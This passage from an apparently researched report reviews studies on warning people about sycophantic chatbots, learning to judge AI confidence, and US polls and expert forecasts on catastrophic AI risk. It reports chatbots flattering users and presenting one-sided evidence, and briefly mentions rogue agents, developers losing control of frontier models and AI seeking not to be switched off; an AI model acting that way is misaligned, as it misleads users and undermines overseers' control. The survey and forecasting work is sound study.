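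The warnings also differed in content. Ibrahim and colleagues warned that the chatbot might agree with people, while Orchinik and Rand warned that it might present one side of the evidence. PsyPost reports that in Rathje and colleagues' research, one-sided facts contributed most to making attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If so, a warning about flattery leaves out what most affects people's attitudes. In the *Science* experiments, too, the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

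The findings on trust may appear to conflict because the questions differed. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about trust in the chatbot people had just used, while Orchinik and Rand asked about trust in generative AI in general. A warning could reduce trust in a particular chatbot without changing trust in generative AI overall.

The two warnings' effects may also be closer in size than the headlines suggest. Orchinik and Rand's figures imply that their warning reduced persuasion by roughly 0.15 standard deviations, which is within the range Ibrahim and colleagues found for people's belief that they were right (up to 0.20). Both warnings may have had a similar small effect, which looks larger for persuasion because the shift in political views was modest, while the effect of flattery was strong.

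A warning about a particular message may work better than a general one. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics during the chat. People who used it moved 3.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was pushing, compared with 15.3 points for people without it. Because the interface pointed out the tactics for them, this doesn't show that they learned to spot the tactics themselves.

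### Less persuasion is not better judgment

Suppose a chatbot can move people 10 points toward a false claim and 10 points toward a true one. A warning that halves both effects leaves people 5 points better off in the first case and 5 points worse off in the second. It has made them more skeptical of the chatbot without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. Orchinik and Rand tested only political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their results can't distinguish general skepticism from discernment, and they call for research on whether warnings also weaken beneficial persuasion. Stable trust in AI doesn't rule out general skepticism about its political arguments, since a person can think well of AI overall and still discount every political argument it makes, sound or not.

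Some warnings do seem to weaken accurate persuasion. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's (2026) *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT a misconception they held about economic policy. ChatGPT corrected them less successfully when they had first been told it was politically biased. That warning alleged a partisan slant, which may provoke more resistance than Orchinik and Rand's general wording, but the result shows that doubt about a chatbot can leave people with mistaken beliefs.

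LLMimic had a similar drawback, because it reduced persuasion for the charity as well as for the pointless request. Fan and colleagues see signs of discernment in the size of the payments. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more than the control group to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the pointless request ($43 against $61). The groups were small and the money was imaginary, and the researchers acknowledge that the game may build general resistance to persuasion.

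In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking with a measurably sycophantic AI still moved people's choices away from their first leanings and made those choices more accurate, although a more sycophantic version reduced the benefit. Someone who ignored that AI because of a warning label would have made worse decisions.

Misinformation researchers have worked on this problem for longer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 inoculation experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable content from unreliable without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies in which people learned to spot emotional manipulation but got no better at judging what was true unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this work used posts and headlines, not conversations. A lesson on sycophancy may also need a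 reminder about accuracy, because a pupil who notices that a chatbot is agreeing with her still has to find out whether she is right.

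## Practice, feedback and product design compared with instruction

People can learn when to rely on an AI by judging its answers and finding out straight away which were right. In one experiment, this improved their judgment far more than any lesson or warning described so far, although the task was artificial and much easier than judging a chatbot. Among changes to AI products, links to sources helped a little, while explanations mostly made people accept more answers, right and wrong. There is still a case for teaching, because people rarely find out in everyday use which answers were wrong, and they can't redesign the products they use.

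### Learning to read an AI's confidence

Some AI systems report how confident they are in an answer, but many are overconfident. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this.

Li and Steyvers had 200 participants each watch 50 one-second animations of colored dots. After each one, an AI said which color had the most dots and gave its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether the AI was right, then immediately learned whether they were correct. The experiment took about nine minutes. Li and Steyvers had secretly made the numbers of dots equal, so looking harder didn't help and the only thing participants could learn was what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time.

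Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI. The table gives the typical confidence in each version, calculated from the settings that Li and Steyvers report.

| Version | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
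| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People improved with all four AIs. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at the start. By the end they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones, which gives a d' of about 2.3. With the standard AI, d' rose from about 0.6 to 2.2. The French workshop pupils had a d' only 0.25 above the control group's. But the dots task was unusually easy to learn, since someone who read the confidence scores perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, and chatbots rarely give such a clear signal.

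Li and Steyvers also built a model of how people learned, which separates general trust from judgment:

log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of the AI's reported confidence

Log-odds express a probability on a scale where 50% is 0, higher probabilities are positive and lower ones are negative. The number b is a person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how much weight she gives to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to how much the result surprised her.

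With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.6 to −1.9. At the start, a person who saw a confidence score of 50% would have thought the AI had about a 65% chance of being right, but by the end only about 13%. With the underconfident AI, the estimate for the same 50% score rose from about 64% to about 92%. In these two versions and the standard one, w also rose from about 0.5 to almost 3, as people learned to use the confidence scores to tell right answers from wrong ones. A change in b alone would only have moved people's acceptance threshold.

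Many people failed to learn the reversed pattern, in which high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they correctly judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers. Non-learners made up 44% of people with the reversed AI and fewer than 15% with the other AIs. Like everyone else, they first assumed that higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be right. They ended up giving confidence almost no weight instead of treating it as a sign of error.

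Real systems are much more likely to be overconfident than to have reversed confidence, so this failure matters less in practice. It does suggest that practice is better for adjusting a roughly correct belief than for replacing a wrong one. One sentence of instruction, "this AI is usually wrong when it sounds sure", might have helped the non-learners more than another 50 trials, though nobody in the experiment received one.

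### Changing how confident the AI sounds

Developers could instead make the AI's confidence more accurate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that people read statements without words like "maybe" as confident, and suggests training models to convey how unsure they are.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how much it matters whether an AI's stated confidence matches its correctness. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The label was appropriate in eight puzzles (high when the AI was right or low when it was wrong), misleading in seven and medium in five.

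People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label suited the suggestion and by only 2 when it was misleading. This shows that people follow such labels, and that a product with bad ones can undo the benefit of good advice. It doesn't show whether people can learn to allow for bad labels, because eight labels were suitable and seven were misleading. High confidence was therefore almost no guide to whether the AI was right, and people had no steady pattern to learn, unlike in the dots experiment.

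### Disclaimers, explanations and sources

Two other experiments compared features that chatbot makers could add. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people two hard reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and asked them to estimate how many beans were in two jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw plain advice, while others saw a disclaimer asking them to verify it, red highlighting on words the model had assigned lower probability, or reasoning without a final answer.

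In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. In both experiments, the researchers made half the AI's answers wrong. The d' values below are calculated from the shares they report.

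| Experiment | Feature | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (law school questions) | Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| | Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| | Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| | Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67% | 78% | −0.3 |
| | Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.2 |
| | Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.2 |
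| | Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.1 |

On the law school questions, the disclaimer did best and was the only feature to significantly improve Bo, Wan and Anderson's measure of appropriate reliance. But this result could easily be chance, because it was only just significant (p = .04), they ran many such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and no feature significantly improved the measure in the jar task. They also warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer that appears on every answer.

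Their measure divides the share of right advice accepted by the share of wrong advice accepted, which tends to favor skeptics. In the earlier worked example, the learner before the course would score 1.5 and the skeptic 2.1, although their d' is almost the same. This bias doesn't explain the disclaimer's result, since people who saw the disclaimer also accepted more right advice. But it makes the higher scores for the other two features less impressive, because people who saw those features accepted less advice of both kinds.

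In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. They also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was right and had no sources, 71% of people wanted to ask one if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

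The negative d' values mean that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. People also didn't answer alone first, so some of the agreement reflects what they already believed.

Sources help most when people open them, but 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open any. Those who opened a source may have been more careful to begin with, and even they were usually wrong. All the links in the experiment were real. Broken or invented links might only make a wrong answer look credible.

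People were also less likely to agree with wrong answers when the explanations visibly contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so the difference may partly reflect those questions. It is discouraging that people still agreed with most of the contradictory answers, much as many Estonian students accepted ChatGPT's answer about an object weighing minus 200 grams.

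Slowing people down doesn't always make their judgments more accurate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested three designs meant to make people think harder about an AI's plan for a writing task. Only one, which used "what if" questions, ranked above no intervention for accuracy.

### Two studies of showing people more

Makers can also describe a system's limits when people first use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK, who rated their trust in an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Beforehand, one group got only basic information. Three others also saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, or both. A fifth group saw both kinds of example and learned that slightly blurring or rotating a photo could greatly change the AI's prediction.

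People who learned about this weakness trusted the predictions about six points more, on a 100-point scale, than people who got only basic information. But they also saw examples, so that difference combines the effect of learning about the weakness with the effect of the examples. The difference was small and not significant when they were compared with people who saw the same two kinds of example but didn't learn about the weakness. The kind of example made no difference either.

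Ventura and colleagues also did not find that people's trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases, although the statistical models meant to test this directly didn't work reliably. Experience without feedback often fails to improve calibration, and participants never learned the true diagnoses, so they didn't find out which predictions were wrong. The study measured trust ratings, not whether people would have followed the AI.

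Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, gave people feedback on their own behavior rather than instruction. The 704 participants practiced sums with fractions, most of them with a chatbot that gave complete answers only on request, then took a test without it. After each practice question, some people read a short note on how much of the work they had handed to the chatbot and what that meant for their practice. Their odds of asking for a complete answer were 53% lower, and their odds of getting a test question right were 51% higher. Both results are borderline because the 95% intervals reach or cross "no effect".

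In the same experiment, awarding fewer points to people who asked for more help didn't significantly change how often they asked for complete answers or how they did on the test. The notes didn't make people better at predicting their scores or at telling which of their own answers were right. Maier and colleagues changed how much people depended on the chatbot, but didn't test whether people reject wrong answers.

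### Why everyday use teaches so little

Nine minutes of feedback can teach people a lot, but daily use may not make them good judges of chatbots because they seldom find out which answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people adjusted their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few interactions when they learned the correct answers. It also notes that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes errors hard to notice.

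Everyday use gives people more chances to notice overreliance than underreliance, and many errors of both kinds stay hidden. A traveler who follows a chatbot's wrong advice about the last train may miss it and learn from the mistake. If she ignores correct advice and takes a taxi, she will probably never know that the train was running. Someone who asks why a medieval kingdom collapsed may never find out whether the answer was right.

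Repetition without feedback doesn't seem to help much. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI advised participants on whether people were over or under 21. The participants received no explicit feedback and showed no overall learning. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites Lu and Yin's finding that people with limited feedback fall back on rules of thumb that can cause both overreliance and underreliance. One such rule would be judging a chatbot by how often it agrees with you, which would favor sycophantic chatbots.

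Feedback on one task can also mislead people about another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that when people rated an AI 10 points more reliable on one task, they expected it to be about 3 to 4 points more reliable on the next, even if the tasks were unrelated. Someone who has seen a chatbot write excellent emails may trust its legal advice slightly too much.

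Feedback is also scarce in research. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI. Only six of those studies told participants how their decisions had turned out. Many disappointing results may therefore come from experiments that gave participants no fair chance to learn.

### When the model changes

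What people learn about one model may not hold for the next, so they may trust a better model too little or miss a new kind of error. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how people's performance with an AI can drop sharply after an update and recover only as they learn how the new version behaves. Some people may also assume that a newer version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

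Users can't easily prepare for model updates because, as *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) notes, they typically have no say in them and no record of what changed. *Update Opacity* (2026) similarly notes that an unannounced change can undermine users' calibration without their noticing. However, a habit such as opening the source will remain useful after most updates.

### The case for teaching people anyway

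A well-designed product can help everyone who uses it, including people who would never take a course. But people use many AI products at work, at school and on their phones, and most people can't change how these products work. If a company adds good sources to its chatbot, that doesn't help someone whose employer has bought a different one.

Companies may also not want every change that would help, because those that judge a product by ratings and use have good reason to make it sound sure. People in the study by Fregosi and colleagues rated suggestions labelled with high confidence as more useful than those labelled with low confidence (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), and whether the label was suitable mattered much less. All three features in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* made people rate the advice as less helpful. Flattery also made people more eager to return to a chatbot.

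Companies can still profit from some features that improve judgment. Kim and colleagues found that people liked answers with sources, and liked answers with both sources and explanations best. Companies have less reason to show a warning like "low confidence", even when it is accurate.

Teaching and design also depend on each other. A course that tells people to open sources needs products that provide them, and sources do little for the majority who never open them. None of these experiments compared a good lesson alone, a good product alone and both together, so they can't show which should get more money.

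### What scored practice could look like

A course could supply the feedback that everyday use lacks. Learners would judge current chatbots' answers, say how sure they are, and immediately see which answers were right and how they could have spotted the wrong ones. The dots experiment suggests that 50 short judgments fit into a few minutes, though real answers take longer to read. Teachers would need an answer key, which a ministry or university could write once and share.

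The scoring should reward neither enthusiasm for AI nor blanket skepticism. Suppose the student with ten references, eight real and two invented, has time to look up three. She gains one point for each real reference she keeps and loses four for each invented one she keeps.

| What she does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Keeps all ten | 0 |
| Discards all ten | 0 |
| Looks up three at random and discards any invented ones | 2.4 |
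| Looks up the most obscure three, which include both invented ones | 8 |

The exercise teaches her whether to look and where, and she can score above zero only by telling the references apart.

Practice full of errors could make people too suspicious of a good chatbot. To avoid this, a course could begin with many errors so that learners come to recognize them, then finish with a realistic mix of right and wrong answers and tell learners roughly how often the current model is wrong. Using answers from two or three chatbots would make learners less likely to assume that all chatbots behave the same way.

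Li and Steyvers tested people in a single session and didn't check whether the learning lasted or carried over to other tasks. A course should therefore test learners again some weeks later, on a new subject, with a different model and no feedback until the end. It would also have to replace its questions when the models improve, or learners will learn to spot mistakes that chatbots no longer make.

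## What the public believes about frontier AI risk

Most Americans say advanced AI worries them, but few rank it among the most important political issues. A forecasting panel asked experts and the public how likely AI was to cause a serious disaster, and the public gave lower odds. Most forecasters in both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. Researchers know less about whether learning about AI changes people's beliefs about its dangers.

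### Why skill with chatbots may not carry over

People who judge chatbot answers repeat the same kind of task and can often check the result. A student who gets ten references from a chatbot can look each one up and learn which kinds to doubt. To judge how dangerous frontier AI is, the student has to estimate the chance of something that has not happened, involving systems that nobody has built yet. The answer also depends on what companies and governments do in the meantime. Teachers therefore can't give students a set of past cases to practice on and check their estimates against.

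Skill in one task therefore does not necessarily help with the other. She can know that obscure references are risky without knowing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or whether its operators could stop it. A lesson on chatbot errors could even mislead her about the larger risks. Teachers who laughed at the misspelled AI map might conclude that AI is too stupid to do much harm, although a system can be bad at labeling maps and very good at breaking into computers. Conversely, a person who fears superhuman AI might reject a chatbot's correct advice about a tax form.

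### What Americans tell pollsters

Surveys about AI or technology ending human life have produced very different figures. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll from late September, after public warnings about rogue AI agents. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll published two weeks earlier. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* presents a poll for the magazine The Argument. The polling company YouGov asked about technology in general.

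| What pollsters asked about | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Quinnipiac University, US adults, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The risk that AI could destroy humanity | The Express Tribune, Americans, September 2026 | About two-thirds see a moderate risk |
| Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | YouGov, Americans | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
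| Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Jain, 3,008 registered US voters, May 29 to June 3, 2026 | 27% say it is likely |

The YouGov figure is lower than Quinnipiac's, though it should be at least as high because YouGov asked about technology in general, which includes AI. This is probably because "will cause" sounds more certain than "could potentially threaten", and because people asked about technology in general may not think of AI.

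The 73% and the 27% needn't conflict either. A passenger who learned that her plane had a 5% chance of crashing would be very concerned while still thinking a crash unlikely. To find out whether a course has changed beliefs about AI risk, organizers should therefore ask identically worded questions before and after it, preferably ones that ask for a probability.

Few voters treat AI risk as a priority. Jain reports that only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. He concludes that this last group doesn't care. Some of them may instead think their vote can't affect the outcome, or may have said "likely" without much thought.

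When Quinnipiac asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. But most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

Political identity seems to affect these answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Advances in AI alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried, since both groups lived through them. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

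Americans mostly want AI companies to slow down. When Quinnipiac offered people four options for what the companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, had 86% support. In an October poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and eight in ten wanted to keep it under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). But many don't object to the technology itself. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) study, 49.5% of Americans rejected the claim that creating AI would be wrong no matter its benefits.

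People have little confidence in those who would have to manage the risk. Quinnipiac found that 24% have "a lot" or "some" trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The October poll found little confidence in either political party to manage AI. Low trust may be one reason people worry about AI, because someone who expects companies to cut corners will reasonably expect more accidents.

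All of these polls surveyed Americans. People in countries with different governments and no large AI companies of their own may see the risk differently.

### The same question for experts and the public

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) offers a more direct comparison because it asks the same questions of AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. Its survey of May 19 to June 10, 2026 asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answers were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

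The public tells pollsters it is very worried about AI, but it considers a serious AI disaster much less likely than experts do. One possible reason is that people underestimate how small risks add up. If the risk were the same every year, a 4% annual chance would come to about 62% by the end of 2050, and an annual chance of just under 2% would come to 35%. People may also be worried about other things, such as jobs or the end of humanity, and have given little thought to failures of the power grid. Experts and superforecasters most often expected the disaster to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

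A much worse event would be a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts gave separate forecasts for slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall forecasts and those of four leading AI models, which the institute queried on September 10.

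| Median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The median expert thinks such a catastrophe is unlikely even if progress is rapid. But a 5% chance of an event that would kill more than 800 million people is a large risk, so an expert who gives this forecast can support strict safety rules without contradiction. The AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test, which is a reason to take the models' forecasts seriously, but no forecaster, human or AI, has a track record of predicting catastrophes on this scale.

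### Where experts disagree with each other

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or permanently and severely disempower it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5% and an average of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. A minority gave very high probabilities, which raised the average well above the median. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of extinction within the next few decades at 25%.

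Another large survey seems to point the other way. In 2024, researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" They summarize the results in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* According to its subtitle, their survey "suggests not". Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of these researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the reverse.

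The two surveys can be reconciled because they measure different things. The UCL question captures what comes to mind first, while the AI Impacts question requires people to estimate the probability of an outcome that some of them may rarely consider. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still name misinformation as her greatest worry because it is already happening.

AI researchers' views may also have changed since 2024. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is closer to the public's view, but it doesn't show that researchers now expect extinction, since they could want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or job losses.

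The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035, and they agreed on almost nothing except that governments are failing to keep pace (Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). That view matches the public's low confidence in politicians.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

AI researchers seem to have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by decades. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 of them when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by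 October.

Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. For example, most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person about three hours, with an 80% success rate. AI reached that level in April. Todd also reports his own errors, such as giving only a 7% chance that AI would make this kind of breakthrough in mathematics by the end of 2027. Forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

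These misses matter for the risk forecasts because the experts think faster progress is riskier. They put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. If progress has been faster than they expected, their overall figure of 2% is probably too low by their own reasoning. But fast progress in mathematics and programming doesn't guarantee the panel's rapid scenario, which also requires AI to match the best humans at physical tasks.

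The public's forecasts of slow AI progress are also some of the best available evidence of what people know about current systems. Someone who thinks AI is no more capable than it was two years ago will misjudge both how useful it is and how much damage it could do.

Incidents can make a survey outdated as quickly as new capabilities can. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led a survey of US national security professionals, says that developers lost control of frontier models several times after it closed, and that these incidents would surely have influenced the answers (Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*).

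### Do people who know more worry more?

The evidence doesn't show that knowledge consistently makes people either calmer or more alarmed about AI. Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI feared it more. This suggests that basic knowledge reduces fear, but they measured fear of AI in general, not how likely people thought a catastrophe was.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and not being switched off. Learning these ideas may raise people's concern, but people who are already concerned are also more likely to read about them.

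In the YouGov poll, people who had ever worked in the technology industry were about as likely as Americans overall to be concerned that a technology would end the human race (43% compared with 41%). Many jobs in the industry have nothing to do with AI, so this is weak evidence about how knowledge of AI affects concern.

Using AI doesn't seem to reassure people much. In a March poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans used AI for research, but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time, and 80% were concerned about AI. Gallup found that young adults have become more negative about AI even as they have taken it up. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* links some of the worry to jobs, so the worry isn't necessarily about catastrophe.

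All of this evidence is correlational, and a course could have a different effect. Of the course evaluations described earlier, the Australian workshop's came closest to measuring a course's effect on beliefs about AI risk. Pupils' answers on whether AI would have a positive effect on society barely changed, but a pupil can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think it has a small chance of ending in disaster.

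### An hour that changed people's estimates

Kestin and Soares measured beliefs about extinction before and after a public event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and a co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and for another 13 minutes from the audience.

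The survey used the AI Impacts question, but with the added assumption that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 people did not change their answer.

The 15 people who had heard little about the subject before changed their estimates most. Nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Their confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The two groups had started with similar estimates, so the event created a difference between them.

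Kestin and Soares interpret the newcomers' greater confidence as a sign that they updated their beliefs. It could equally mean that they heard a skilled speaker make a persuasive case and had no counterarguments. A speaker who thought the danger small might have moved them just as confidently in the other direction. The experts' reaction is slight evidence for this, though two people are too few to show a trend.

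The study also had no control group, and the speaker and the moderator wrote it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book with an alarming title, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with it in the second survey, which they took right afterward. Nobody surveyed them again a month later. The study shows that an hour of argument can change what people say about extinction, but it does not show whether their estimates became more accurate.

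Making a danger vivid may change attitudes less than it seems to. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a tool in which people work with an AI to write a story about how a distant policy risk would affect their own lives. The researchers warn that stories about one person may not change people's views of the wider system, and that adding detail can make a story less believable.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

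Many critics think warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes this objection and lists discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as neglected problems. If the critics are right, a course that covers catastrophe could leave pupils less concerned about an unfair hiring algorithm.

In three online experiments with 10,800 people, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more to begin with. Americans had the same priorities in the YouGov poll on technology, where 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, about twice the share concerned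 about the end of the human race.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which one worry pushes out another in a person's mind. These experiments on individuals can't settle whether institutions become distracted. A parliament that spends a month on extinction has a month less for hiring algorithms, and a research funder has a fixed budget.

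*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains what critics would have to prove to support this institutional version of the argument. They say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, makes technology executives more prominent, and lets companies steer debate toward the future. For each claim, they would need to show that the effect exists, that talk of extinction causes it, and that it reduces action on present harms. Survey experiments can't supply that evidence, but researchers could compare what legislatures debated and what funders supported before and after extinction became a common topic.

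## What a calibrated understanding of frontier AI risk would require

A person has a calibrated understanding of frontier AI risk if her confidence in each claim about the risk matches the evidence for it. For example, she could be almost certain that AI agents have broken into real computer systems, but unsure whether AI will take control away from humans within three years. Her level of worry doesn't show how well she understands the subject, since people can be worried or calm for good or bad reasons.

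### Why calibration is harder here

People can't learn to judge the risk of a catastrophe from feedback the way participants in the colored-dots experiment learned to judge the AI. No AI takeover has happened, and anyone who wrongly thought one impossible would discover the mistake too late for the lesson to help.

Years without a disaster are only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an AI takeover in any given year is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. A year without a takeover is 99% likely if the lower figure is right and 90% likely if the higher one is, so after one such year her confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50% to about 52%. After ten such years, it should still be only 72%. Even this assumes that the risk stays the same, but AI systems change so fast that a safe year may be little evidence that the next one will be safe.

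Experts can't replace the missing feedback, because they disagree widely and a single expert sometimes gives different figures. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) quote two estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. He put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years at 10%, and elsewhere put the "existential threat" at more than 50%. The estimates needn't contradict each other, since only the first has a time limit, but a pupil who wanted to adopt Hinton's view would have to choose between them.

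### Fitting the evidence or copying an expert

Pupils with a calibrated understanding of frontier AI risk would reject estimates that the evidence can't support and accept that people can disagree about the rest. If a course only taught them an expert's estimate, they would be as accurate as the expert but wouldn't know when to abandon the figure.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks the risk of an AI takeover within a year is closer to 10% than to 1%. Suppose a reader gives his 10% figure one chance in ten of being correct and otherwise assumes no risk. Her estimate should then be 1%. To reach 0.01%, she would have to give his view only one chance in a thousand, which is a very confident judgment about a disputed subject. To reach 95%, she would have to be similarly confident that everyone who expects slower change is wrong.

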